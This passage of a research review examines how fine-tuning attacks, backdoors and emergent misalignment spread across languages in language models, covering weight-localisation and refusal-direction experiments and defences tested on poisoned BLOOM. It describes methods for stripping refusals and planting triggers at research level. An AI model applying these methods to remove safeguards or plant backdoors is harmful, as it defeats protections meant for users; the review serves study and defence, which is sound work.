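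Fine-tuning in any of the languages the team used, not just English, raised the violation rate in all the others. When tuned on Chinese, Qwen-2 even gave harmful answers more often in English than in Chinese.

Small differences between languages in these results may not mean much. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup can shift safety scores by surprising amounts, and Poppi and colleagues give only one rate for each combination of languages. But random variation can hardly explain rises of 31 to 60 points in every language and both models.

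### Question answering after the attack

Poppi and colleagues tested the attacked models on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, to check whether the attack had damaged them in other ways. They concluded that the models kept their ability to answer questions in many languages.

The Llama results support this. The team used five languages to test copies tuned on English, French and Hindi, and no score fell by more than three points. The Qwen-2 results are more mixed. After English tuning, the model's score rose slightly in English and Chinese, but fell from 64.5% to 60.9% in Italian, from 54.2% to 51.1% in Arabic and from 50.5% to 42.0% in Bengali.

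The attack may not have caused the fall in Bengali. Copies tuned on Italian and Chinese scored 42.0% and 42.4% in Bengali, and copies that took only a fifth of their weights from an attacked model scored 42.0% or 42.1%. It would be odd for such different changes to lower the score by almost the same amount. Perhaps the researchers measured the original model under slightly different conditions.

A developer who checked only exam scores would probably have missed both the attack on Llama and the backdoors in BLOOM. However, a fine-tuning attack is much easier to find with a direct test than a backdoor is, because the tester can send harmful requests without having to guess a trigger.

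### Does safety training spread as well as its removal?

Earlier research had suggested that safety training spreads poorly from English to other languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that jailbreaks translated into languages with little training data worked on GPT-4. Deng and colleagues found a similar weakness the same year, and distinguished attackers who translate a request on purpose from ordinary users who get unsafe answers because they write in a poorly covered language. Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal training in English carried over poorly even to Mandarin Chinese, which has plenty of training data.

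Together with the attack by Poppi and colleagues, these findings suggest that harmful examples in one language remove refusals in every language, while good examples in English protect the other languages unevenly. If so, developers would have to teach safety in many languages, but an attacker could remove it using only one.

More recent evidence is mixed. Dan and colleagues still conclude in their 2026 survey that safety training does not transfer uniformly between languages. BlueDot Impact's blog post *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* compares safety tuning in English with tuning on translated examples that include step-by-step reasoning. The model tuned on the translated examples often did better even on English tests, although its results in Hindi were less consistent. This suggests that developers can add other languages to the safety data without making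 the model less safe in English, though a blog post is weak evidence.

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) found a related gap in medical advice, using a scale where negative scores mean harmful advice. Five models small enough to run locally averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, a major West African language, while the one frontier model tested stayed out of the harmful range. Models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, and often did worse. The paper suggests that this training was in English and did not carry over, but the contents of the training data could not be checked. The scores measure whether advice was correct, so they show that useful knowledge can fail to transfer, which is a different problem from a failure to refuse.

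By contrast, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that, before fine-tuning, six small models usually complied with fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, for example, complied with 30.2% of the requests in English, 17.7% in Portuguese and 16.6% in Hindi. The model may have understood less in Hindi, or written answers too poor to count as compliance, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was safer in that language.

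The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from different kinds of experiments. Shen and colleagues added refusals in English and tested for them in other languages. Poppi and colleagues removed refusals from finished models, whose developers may have trained them to refuse in several languages. Qwen-2 gave no harmful answers in Chinese before the attack, but its Chinese developer probably used Chinese safety data, so this result is weak evidence about whether refusals transfer from English.

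People also judge the spread of safety training and the spread of attacks by different standards. They say safety training spreads poorly when a model is noticeably less safe in Bengali than in English, even if it refuses most harmful requests in both. But they say an attack spreads well when the violation rate reaches 40% in Bengali and 51% in English, despite the gap. Before the attack, the highest violation rate in the table was 9.5%, so by that measure both models were fairly safe in all five languages, whatever the reason.

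To test fairly whether removing refusals spreads further across languages than teaching them, researchers would start with a multilingual model that has had no safety training. They would train it to refuse using only English examples, then fine-tune it on harmful English examples to remove the refusals. After each stage, they would measure its refusals in other languages with the same prompts and judges.

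### Why refusals might be easier to remove than to add

Poppi and colleagues think that the attack spreads because the models store safety information in a form that doesn't depend on the language, and they searched for shared weights to support this. But if safety information is shared, we might expect safety training in English to protect all the other languages too, so sharing alone does not explain why the attack spreads better than the protection does.

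A possible answer is that a refusal takes two steps. The model has to recognise that a request is harmful, and it has to respond to that recognition by refusing. In language ℓ, if the model refuses only when it recognises harm, the probability of refusing a harmful request is

$$P(\text{refuses} \mid \ell) = P(\text{recognises harm} \mid \ell) \times P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{recognises harm}, \ell)$$

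English safety training could make a model likely to refuse requests in any language once it recognises them as harmful, but a model that reads Bengali badly may still fail to recognise a harmful Bengali request. A fine-tuning attack only has to make the model less likely to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. If languages share this refusal step, refusals disappear in all of them, including those in which the model recognises harm well.

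In an invented example, a model recognises 98% of harmful requests in English and 70% in Bengali, and refuses 99% of those it recognises in either language. Overall, it refuses about 97% of harmful requests in English and 69% in Bengali. If an attack cuts the refusal rate for recognised requests from 99% to 40%, the model refuses only about 39% of harmful requests in English and 28% in Bengali. Bengali is less protected from the start because the model recognises fewer harmful requests in it, and the attack weakens both languages because they share the refusal step.

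No experiment has measured the two steps separately for this purpose. The finding by Shen and colleagues also complicates the explanation, because if English refusal training spreads poorly to Chinese even in a model that understands Chinese well, poor recognition can't be the whole reason.

Some safe behaviour does spread between languages. One example is detoxification, which makes a model less likely to produce insults, slurs and other toxic text. Xiaochen Li, Yong and Bach reported in 2024 that preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, reduced toxicity across languages. This is compatible with the two-step explanation, since a model can become less likely to write toxic text without first deciding whether a request is harmful. But Dan and colleagues note that this transfer also varies, depending on how similarly the model represents the languages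 and how much data each language has.

The attack may also have spread widely because of its training data. All 100 examples showed the model complying, so nothing in the data opposed a general habit of complying. The lack of clean data in other languages may have helped backdoors spread in GPT-4o in the same way. Poppi and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their experiment can't show how much this matters.

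A simpler possibility is that almost any change to a model's weights breaks its safety training. ShengYun Peng and colleagues found in 2024 that random changes to the weights can destroy a model's safety once they are large enough. If this were the main reason for Poppi and colleagues' results, tuning a model on harmless data should also make it less safe in all its languages.

### Harmless data in nine languages

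Hawkins and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data. They used a language model to write 1,000 English instructions with answers and checked by hand that none dealt with harmful subjects. They translated the data into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog, and used it to fine-tune two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 by training small adapters. The six models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

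They tuned each model on each of the nine languages, with either one or three passes over the data, and repeated each run three times with different random seeds. With the six original models and 27 extra models for testing the training settings, this made

$$6 \times 9 \times 2 \times 3 + 6 + 27 = 357 \text{ models}$$

The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers checked the translated requests and rewrote them where needed. Hawkins and colleagues tested each model in English and in the language of its tuning data, and used another model to judge whether the tested model complied. The main experiment did not test other combinations, such as a model tuned on Portuguese and tested in Hindi, so the only transfer it shows is into English.

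The table gives the share of harmful requests that the smallest model of each family complied with before and after one pass over the harmless data.

| Model | Tuning language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Requests in the tuning language, before | Requests in the tuning language, after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 30.2% | 65.5% |
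| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | 83.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
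| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma became much less safe after fine-tuning, and harmless Hindi data weakened its English refusals more than harmless English data did. Llama also complied with harmful requests more often in English after tuning on Hindi, but less often in Hindi. Qwen3 complied less often in every case, but it had already complied with 83.2% of the English requests before tuning, so it had little safety to lose.

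The larger models changed less on average, but one of them, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, had the largest relative increase in compliance with harmful requests. After tuning on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many in Portuguese as before. In English, the same model generally became more likely to refuse after tuning on another language. The 3-billion-parameter Llama became less safe in English after tuning on any of the nine languages, but its compliance in the tuning language rose only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish.

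A model may comply with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning without having become safer. The smallest Qwen3 model also followed fewer harmless instructions, which suggests that tuning had damaged it more generally. When Hawkins and colleagues trained models for five passes over the data, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because the models could no longer answer properly.

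Some of the results also depend heavily on the training settings. When the factor that multiplies the adapter's effect was reduced from 8 to 2, the smallest Gemma, tuned on Portuguese, complied with 36.8% of English requests instead of 72.0%. For Llama tuned and tested on Hindi, compliance fell from 23.0% to 13.7% with a factor of 8 but rose slightly to 25.3% with a factor of 2.

### What could explain the uneven results

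Hawkins and colleagues found no simple explanation that fit all the models. If tuning made models more compliant by making them more capable, compliance should rise with their scores on a short version of the MMLU exam. It did in the smallest Gemma and, more weakly, in the larger Llama. But in the smaller Llama, compliance rose while the score fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed about the same.

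The researchers also compared the changes in compliance with a ranking of how much data exists online for each language. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance tended to increase more for better-resourced languages when the test was in the tuning language, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. The other ten correlations, including all six for tests in English, were not statistically significant. With only nine languages, this method could easily miss a moderate effect.

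Poor translations may explain some of the Irish results. Native speakers rated 17% of a sample of the Irish tuning data inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The researchers also translated answers back into English for the judge, and these translations were accurate only 74% of the time for Irish and Tagalog, compared with at least 91% for the other languages. But translation quality did not explain the pattern among the remaining languages.

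These results count against the idea that any change to the weights removes safety in all languages, because harmless tuning often lowered compliance instead of raising it. The harmful content of Poppi and colleagues' examples therefore probably mattered, but they didn't report a control model tuned on 100 harmless examples, which would have tested this directly.

The comparison between the studies is loose because they used different models, data and tests. However, Hawkins and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models that Poppi and colleagues attacked. They tuned these models on harmless English or Hindi data with the milder setting and tested them in both languages. Llama complied with more harmful English requests afterwards, especially after English tuning, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters generally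 became less compliant. So harmless tuning may account for part of the effect on Llama, but it is less likely to explain Qwen-2's jump from 0.0% to 50.8%.

The uneven results also qualify the claim that safety is the same in every language. Fine-tuning on harmful examples pushes a model towards complying with harmful requests in all its languages, but harmless examples don't push it in one consistent direction, so their effect can differ by language. A model's languages may share enough for a strong, consistent attack to spread between them, even if harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in Portuguese and not in English.

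For ordinary developers, the second case may be more common than the first. A company that tunes Gemma on harmless Portuguese customer questions has no reason to suspect an attack, and a safety test in English might show an improvement. Dan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which teaching models a new language weakened their refusals, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

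### Emergent misalignment across languages

In the attack by Poppi and colleagues, models that learned to comply with harmful requests in one language also complied in others. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In the best-known example, a model that learns to write insecure code also gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the researchers who discovered this in 2025 also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course. The broad bad behaviour largely disappeared, so the code itself could not have been the cause.

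Removing refusals on one subject can have a similar effect. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in a narrow area, such as cybersecurity, and then checked refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and medical or legal advice. They found that this training could produce emergent misalignment. A harmful data set might therefore affect subjects, as well as languages, that it doesn't contain.

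*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested whether the effect crosses languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on insecure text in English, then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages. It was strongest in those whose internal representations overlapped most with a pattern of misalignment that the languages seemed to share.

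This is a harder kind of transfer than the one Poppi and colleagues found, because both the subject and the language differ from the training data. It also contrasts with the earlier result for Aya Expanse, a larger model in the same series, which learned a backdoor in one language but almost never showed it in others. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but a broad change in behaviour may still spread between languages in a model where a rare trigger works in only one.

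The study tuned one family of small models only on English, so it can't show whether tuning on insecure text in Hausa would affect English as strongly. The link with internal overlap is also only a correlation. The model may simply write better in languages with high overlap, which could make bad answers easier for a judge to recognise.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests how a narrow data set could have such broad effects. It identifies a small set of internal patterns that four unrelated subjects share before any harmful tuning. Removing these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If a model's languages also share these patterns, bad behaviour could spread between them in the same way, but the experiment did not compare languages.

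The size of the effect may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tuned models on bad and then good examples. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the damage and the repair were very sensitive to features such as answer length. Translations of the same answer can differ in length, so a study comparing tuning data in several languages would need to control for length.

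Their results also matter for the supposed asymmetry between removing safety and restoring it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 kinds of misaligned training data, each followed by 12 kinds of good data. Most of the good data sets reduced misalignment to a low level, whether or not they resembled the data that had caused it. If so, repair can spread as widely as damage, at least between tasks. But the rapid repair that Rao and colleagues had seen largely disappeared when they controlled for the length of the answers.

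## What the languages share inside the model

The usual explanation for cross-lingual attacks is that a multilingual model represents its languages in partly the same way, so training in one language changes representations that the others also use. The evidence is much stronger for refusals than for backdoors.

### Correlation and intervention

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Researchers can record these states and check whether they are similar in two languages, which gives correlational evidence. They can also intervene by changing a weight or a hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

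In the cooking assistant example, marmalade questions in Finnish and Portuguese might produce similar hidden states. That similarity could cause penguins to appear in both languages, or it could be a side effect of the model being about to mention penguins. A researcher could find out by copying the hidden state from the Finnish marmalade question into a Portuguese question about soup. If the model then mentioned penguins, the copied state must have carried the backdoor.

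### Hidden states in poisoned BLOOM

He and colleagues offer only correlational evidence for why the backdoor spreads between languages. They recorded the hidden state of the last token of each triggered instruction and compressed it with principal component analysis, which keeps the few dimensions along which the data vary most. They then plotted three groups: instructions in a poisoned language that set off the backdoor, instructions in unpoisoned languages that also did, and instructions in unpoisoned languages that did not. The second group lay closer to the first than the third group did, and they present this as the explanation.

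However, the model predicts the first word of its answer at the last token of the instruction. If a Spanish and a French instruction both lead to the same hateful sentence, their hidden states will probably be similar at that token, even if the model recognised the two triggers in separate ways. The researchers also defined the groups by the model's answers, so their separation is not surprising.

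The grouping in the plot may also partly reflect how well BLOOM knows each language, since the backdoor spread mainly to languages in its planned pre-training data. Running the same instructions through a clean model would show whether the groups were already separate before the poisoning. Another check would be to compare successes and failures within a single language, Russian, where the hateful sentence appeared in about half of the answers.

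### Embeddings and information flow in the toxicity classifiers

Beniwal and colleagues also looked for correlations in their classifiers' sentence embeddings (numerical representations). They grouped the embeddings and calculated silhouette scores, which are positive when an item is closer to its own group than to any other and negative when another group is closer. The European languages behaved similarly to each other and differently from Hindi. They conclude that a backdoor's spread depends more on each language's share of the training data than on whether languages share a script. But Hindi was the only language with a different script, and it also belongs to a different branch of the Indo-European family, so the comparison can't separate these factors.

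The scores also don't explain why the backdoor spread in Gemma but not in Aya. They cover Gemma poisoned in Spanish and Aya poisoned in Hindi or in all six languages, so the two models' poisoned languages never matched.

The researchers also drew two-dimensional maps of the embeddings. In poisoned Gemma, sentences with the trigger spread across the boundaries between languages, and the researchers connect this spread with the backdoor's transfer. But they describe a similar spread in Aya poisoned in Hindi, where the backdoor stayed in Hindi, so the pattern does little to explain transfer. When they poisoned all six languages in Aya, the distances between the languages' embeddings hardly changed, so such distances may not be sensitive enough to reveal a backdoor.

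Finally, Beniwal and colleagues tried to trace the trigger's influence with the LM Transparency Tool, which draws the main routes by which information from the input reaches the model's prediction. They show three examples from Gemma. In two, they poisoned Spanish and tested German or Hindi, and in the third they poisoned and tested English. In all three, the main routes bypassed the trigger.

The trigger clearly affected Gemma's labels, so the tool probably missed how it did so, perhaps because the effect was spread over many weak connections. The tool failed even when the poisoning and testing were both in English, so its failure is not evidence about transfer between languages.

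### Finding the weights behind a fine-tuning attack

The best evidence on shared weights comes from Poppi and colleagues, who developed a method called Safety Information Localization to find the weights through which a fine-tuning attack works. It has five steps:

1. The researchers attack a safe model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples in one language and record how much each weight changes.
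2. They give the original model 16 other harmful requests with harmful answers, in the same language or a different one. For each weight, they calculate the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in that weight would alter the probability of those answers.
3. They multiply each weight's change by its gradient and keep the 20% of weights with the largest results, ignoring the sign.
4. They copy the attacked values of those weights into the original model and leave the rest alone.
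5. They measure the violation rate of the resulting model.

The score of weight i is

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|\left(\theta_i^{\text{attacked}}-\theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i^{\text{safe}}}\right|, \qquad L(x,y)=-\log P(y\mid x;\theta^{\text{safe}})$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a harmful answer, and 𝔼 is the average over the 16 pairs. The loss L is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability. The product inside the bars estimates how much the change in one weight altered the loss, assuming the loss changes linearly with the weight. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a weight can score highly even if its change made the harmful answers less probable.

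The researchers selected weights in steps 1 to 3 and intervened in steps 4 and 5. The intervention worked well when they copied everything they had selected. With 20% of the weights copied, the violation rate in English was close to that of the fully attacked model. When the researchers chose weights only by the size of their change, they had to copy more of them for the same effect.

### Measuring the overlap between languages

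The attack and the 16 test pairs can be in different languages. The researchers can therefore take one model attacked in English and select the weights that matter most for harmful answers in English, then do the same for Italian or Bengali. If γ<sub>A</sub> and γ<sub>B</sub> are the sets of weights selected for languages A and B, and each contains k weights, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|\gamma_A\cap\gamma_B|}{k}$$

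The table illustrates this with an invented model that has ten weights. It lists four of them and omits the other six, whose scores are close to zero. The gradients are absolute values.

| Weight | Change in the attack | English gradient | English score | Thai gradient | Thai score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.03 | 20 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.40 |
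| D | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.20 |

The top 20% is two weights per language, A and B for English and A and C for Thai. Both selections include A, so the overlap is 50%. Weight D changed most but has little effect on the harmful answers, so it is in neither selection. Two random selections of this size would overlap by 20% on average.

Chance is too easy a standard, though, because both languages' scores use the same weight changes. A weight that changed a lot tends to score highly in both, whether or not the languages share anything. Poppi and colleagues therefore added a benign baseline, selecting weights using harmless instructions and answers in the language of the attack. They compared this selection with the one for harmful answers in the same language. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.

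| Language of the attack | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic | Benign baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | – | 90.5% | 71.4% | 67.7% | 61.5% | 36.2% |
| Italian | 83.4% | – | 83.3% | 58.0% | 54.3% | 36.1% |
| Chinese | 69.7% | 84.6% | – | 50.4% | 50.4% | 36.9% |

The overlap in weights between every pair of languages is well above the baseline of about 36%. In Qwen-2, harmful answers in English share more of the weights they depend on with harmful answers in Arabic than with harmless answers in English. The overlap among all five languages was 45.8% after the English attack, 44.2% after the Italian one and 40.7% after the Chinese one. Five random selections of weights would overlap by only 0.16%.

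On Llama 3.1, the benign baseline was higher, at 50% to 53%. After attacks in French and Hindi, the overlaps between pairs of languages were 66.7% to 71.2%, so the gap from the baseline was smaller than in most of the Qwen-2 comparisons. After the English attack, the overlap with each of the four other languages was 98.9%. The team suggests that Llama's internal concepts are more closely aligned with English, which might explain why the overlaps are high but is unlikely to explain why all four are identical.

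The benign baseline also lacks a comparison between harmless answers in different languages. The harmful texts in each language were translated from the same English collection, while the harmless texts came from another, so some of the overlap between languages may come from similar content and style. Measuring the overlap between harmless answers in English and Chinese would show whether languages share more weights for harmful answers than for any translated text. If that overlap were also about 70%, the shared weights would have no special connection with safety.

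### Copying only the shared weights

Poppi and colleagues then copied only the weights selected for all the languages. In Qwen-2, after the English attack, these were about 9% of the weights, because the overlap was 45.8% of the 20% selected. Copying them raised the English violation rate from zero to 31.7%, compared with 50.8% after the full attack. The table also shows how much of the full attack's effect these weights restored in each language.

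| Test language | Violation rate with the shared weights copied | Share of the full attack's rise |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 31.7% | 62% |
| Italian | 22.5% | 37% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 41% |
| Bengali | 29.8% | 67% |
| Arabic | 23.8% | 52% |

The shared weights are enough to weaken refusals in all five languages, but the other changes also matter. A high overlap did not predict a large effect. Italian had the highest overlap with English, yet the shared weights restored the smallest part of the attack in Italian.

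A test in a sixth language, Turkish, is more convincing. Volunteers had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on Turkish instructions, and the model still refused most harmful requests. The researchers then copied in the shared weights, which they had found in the original Llama without using any Turkish data. The violation rate rose from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish and from 0.9% to 25.7% in English. The weights evidently affected something that Turkish also used, even after the volunteers' fine-tuning.

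A stricter control for these experiments would copy an equal number of selected weights that the languages do not share, to test whether the shared ones have an unusually broad effect. In a related test on English requests, copying the weights shared by just two languages raised the violation rate about as much as the full attack did, while a benign comparison model stayed safe. But the paper does not make clear how the team built that model, so it is hard to say what it controls for.

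### The attack can use other weights

Poppi and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they froze the shared weights, which means preventing training from changing them. This suggests that the model also stores its safety training in other weights. They searched the newly attacked model for important weights and copied the ones that all languages shared into the safe model. The violation rate in English was 30.5%, almost the same as with the first set. It was also similar in Italian and Bengali, but somewhat lower in Chinese (16.2%) and Arabic (17.5%).

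The new set had no weights in common with the old one, but the design guaranteed this, because frozen weights do not change and therefore score zero. The evidence that training had worked through other weights comes from the violation rates.

The new selections also overlapped by 99.9% across languages. The shared weights now made up about 20% of the model's weights, up from about 9%, but copying them had a similar or smaller effect. This fits the paper's view that freezing had removed the weights most important for safety, but the remaining weights were still enough for a substantial attack.

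The method finds weights through which an attack can work, but other weights could also work, so the result doesn't show that Qwen-2 stores safety in a particular 9% of its weights. The languages may instead share a pattern in the hidden states that many different sets of weights can change.

### A shared refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported such a pattern in 2024, when they found that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls whether it refuses. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in a hidden state. Researchers usually find the refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from a hidden state h by calculating

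$$h' = h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

This removes only one signal. If the model then answers harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, the direction helps cause its refusals.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) applied this kind of intervention across languages. In one experiment, the researchers found the refusal direction with English data and removed it while models were responding to harmful requests in other languages. In another, they took directions from three non-English languages with different scripts and from different families, and tested how well each worked in other languages. They conclude that languages with safety alignment share the direction.

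Removing a model's English refusal signal and checking whether it still refuses in Korean tests sharing more directly than measuring overlap between weights. If the model used separate signals for the two languages, its Korean refusals should stay mostly intact.

A shared direction fits the two-step account of refusals, in which an attack weakens a refusal step that all the languages use. But the shared direction doesn't show how a fine-tuning attack works. The attack might weaken the refusal signal, or it might leave the signal intact and train later layers to stop responding to it. Measuring the signal in each language before and after the attack would help tell which happened.

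A shared refusal direction might also help explain some backdoor results. GPT-4o could already refuse in many languages, so a backdoor planted in French may only have had to activate an existing signal. There is no such signal for a brand name, which would fit the finding that brand-name backdoors spread less reliably. He et al. did not test this explanation, and it would not explain the results for BLOOM, which had no refusal training before the attack.

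### Harmless triggers in the Gaperon models

It is easier to study how a backdoor works inside a model when researchers know the exact trigger and can measure its effect precisely. Both are possible with the Gaperon models, which Godey and colleagues introduced in 2025. The models have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and their training data contain a large amount of French and very little German. The developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training, each triggered by a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German.

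It is easier to measure whether the next word is French than to judge whether an answer is harmful, and releasing a model that switches languages is much less dangerous than releasing one that writes insecure code. The same five researchers in Paris carried out two studies of language-switching backdoors in 2026, both using activation patching. They ran the model on a text with the real trigger and recorded the output of one component. They then ran it on a text with a broken or fake trigger, replaced that component's output with the recorded one, and measured how far the model shifted towards French or German.

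### Triggers that reuse language components

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct first token in French or German, and kept the top ten. They then made a second list without any trigger, comparing texts that began in French or German with texts that began in English, to identify the heads that normally determine the model's output language.

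Depending on the model and language, the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. The paper reports this as a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected value for random lists is below 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, so the backdoors had not created these heads.

The team also switched off the heads that were on both lists. This made German text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, so they don't depend on the shared heads for French, even though those heads can carry the signal for it. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had seen so much French that they had other ways to produce it.

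### A detour through the middle layers

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, many attention heads gather information about the trigger words at the trigger's last token. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. In the final layer, a component that processes each token separately turns this information into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

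The signal to switch to French is harder to find in the layers in between. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a hidden state whether a text was French or English. The probes correctly identified ordinary French at every layer, but they classified text with the trigger as English in layers 17 to 26. Yet corrupting the hidden state of the trigger's last token at any layer almost completely stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present in a form the probes could not detect.

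The researchers propose that the signal travels through a separate subspace, a set of directions unrelated to the usual difference between French and English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists. In most of the layers where the probes failed, the difference between French and English was inconsistent across sentence pairs. The researchers acknowledge that these layers therefore had no stable French-English direction that the signal could be separate from.

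The probes may also have been right, because the text before the switch was English apart from the three Latin words. They were trained on texts wholly in French or English, so they may have detected the language of the text so far rather than the language of the next word, which the trigger affects. A useful comparison would be an English sentence that asks for a French translation. If the probes also classified it as English until the last layers, the detour would not be specific to backdoors.

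### Do the two findings conflict?

The two findings are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of the model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes failed. The trigger's signal could travel separately from ordinary French through the middle of the model and join the usual language components near the end. The detour study also finds that the last layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

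The two studies disagree about some details. The detour study found no single component between layers 8 and 30 that made a clear positive contribution, except the attention heads in layer 17, whose contribution varied. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads in layers 27 and 30 among the most important. The difference in methods could explain this. One study replaced the trigger with similar fake Latin words and measured the probability of one particular token, while the other mostly replaced it with random noise and measured a general preference for French over English.

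Neither study tested whether a backdoor planted in one language works in another. The French and German triggers shared three of their ten most important heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. Larger models therefore handled two similar backdoors with more of the same components, which resembles the growth of transfer with model size in BLOOM. But the developers had planted both Gaperon backdoors, so the overlap doesn't show that either one had spread.

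Researchers could use the same method to test the usual explanation for cross-lingual backdoors directly. They could take the BLOOM model poisoned in Spanish and Indonesian, record its hidden states on a Spanish instruction with the trigger, and copy those states, one layer at a time, into the model's run on a French instruction without the trigger. If states from the early or middle layers made the model produce the hateful sentence, the two languages would share part of the backdoor. If only states from the last layers had this effect, the languages might share only the planted answer.

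## Defences and how they fare across languages

He et al. tested four defences on the BLOOM model they had poisoned in Spanish and Indonesian. Three of them lowered the average success rate of the hateful-sentence attack only from 61.6% to between 51.9% and 54.7%, and left it at 100% in both poisoned languages. The fourth, CleanGen, reduced it to zero in every language, but it needs a second model that the defender can trust. Most of the evidence on newer defences comes from English data, and many of these defences work poorly even in English when the model or the attack changes.

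### Four defences on poisoned BLOOM

The table shows how often the hateful sentence appeared in each language with each defence.

| Test language | No defence | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | BEEAR | CleanGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
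| French | 98.7% | 51.3% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 96.3% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| English | 95.0% | 73.5% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Chinese | 92.3% | not reported | 58.8% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 46.8% | 37.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
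| German | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Published average | 61.6% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

ONION's average covers only 11 languages because the Chinese result is missing. Those 11 languages average 58.8% without a defence, so ONION lowered the rate by about 7 points, not 10. The three weaker defences therefore had similar average effects, but they helped in different languages. French and English account for about nine-tenths of ONION's improvement, and Russian alone for more than half of BEEAR's.

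### Deleting surprising words

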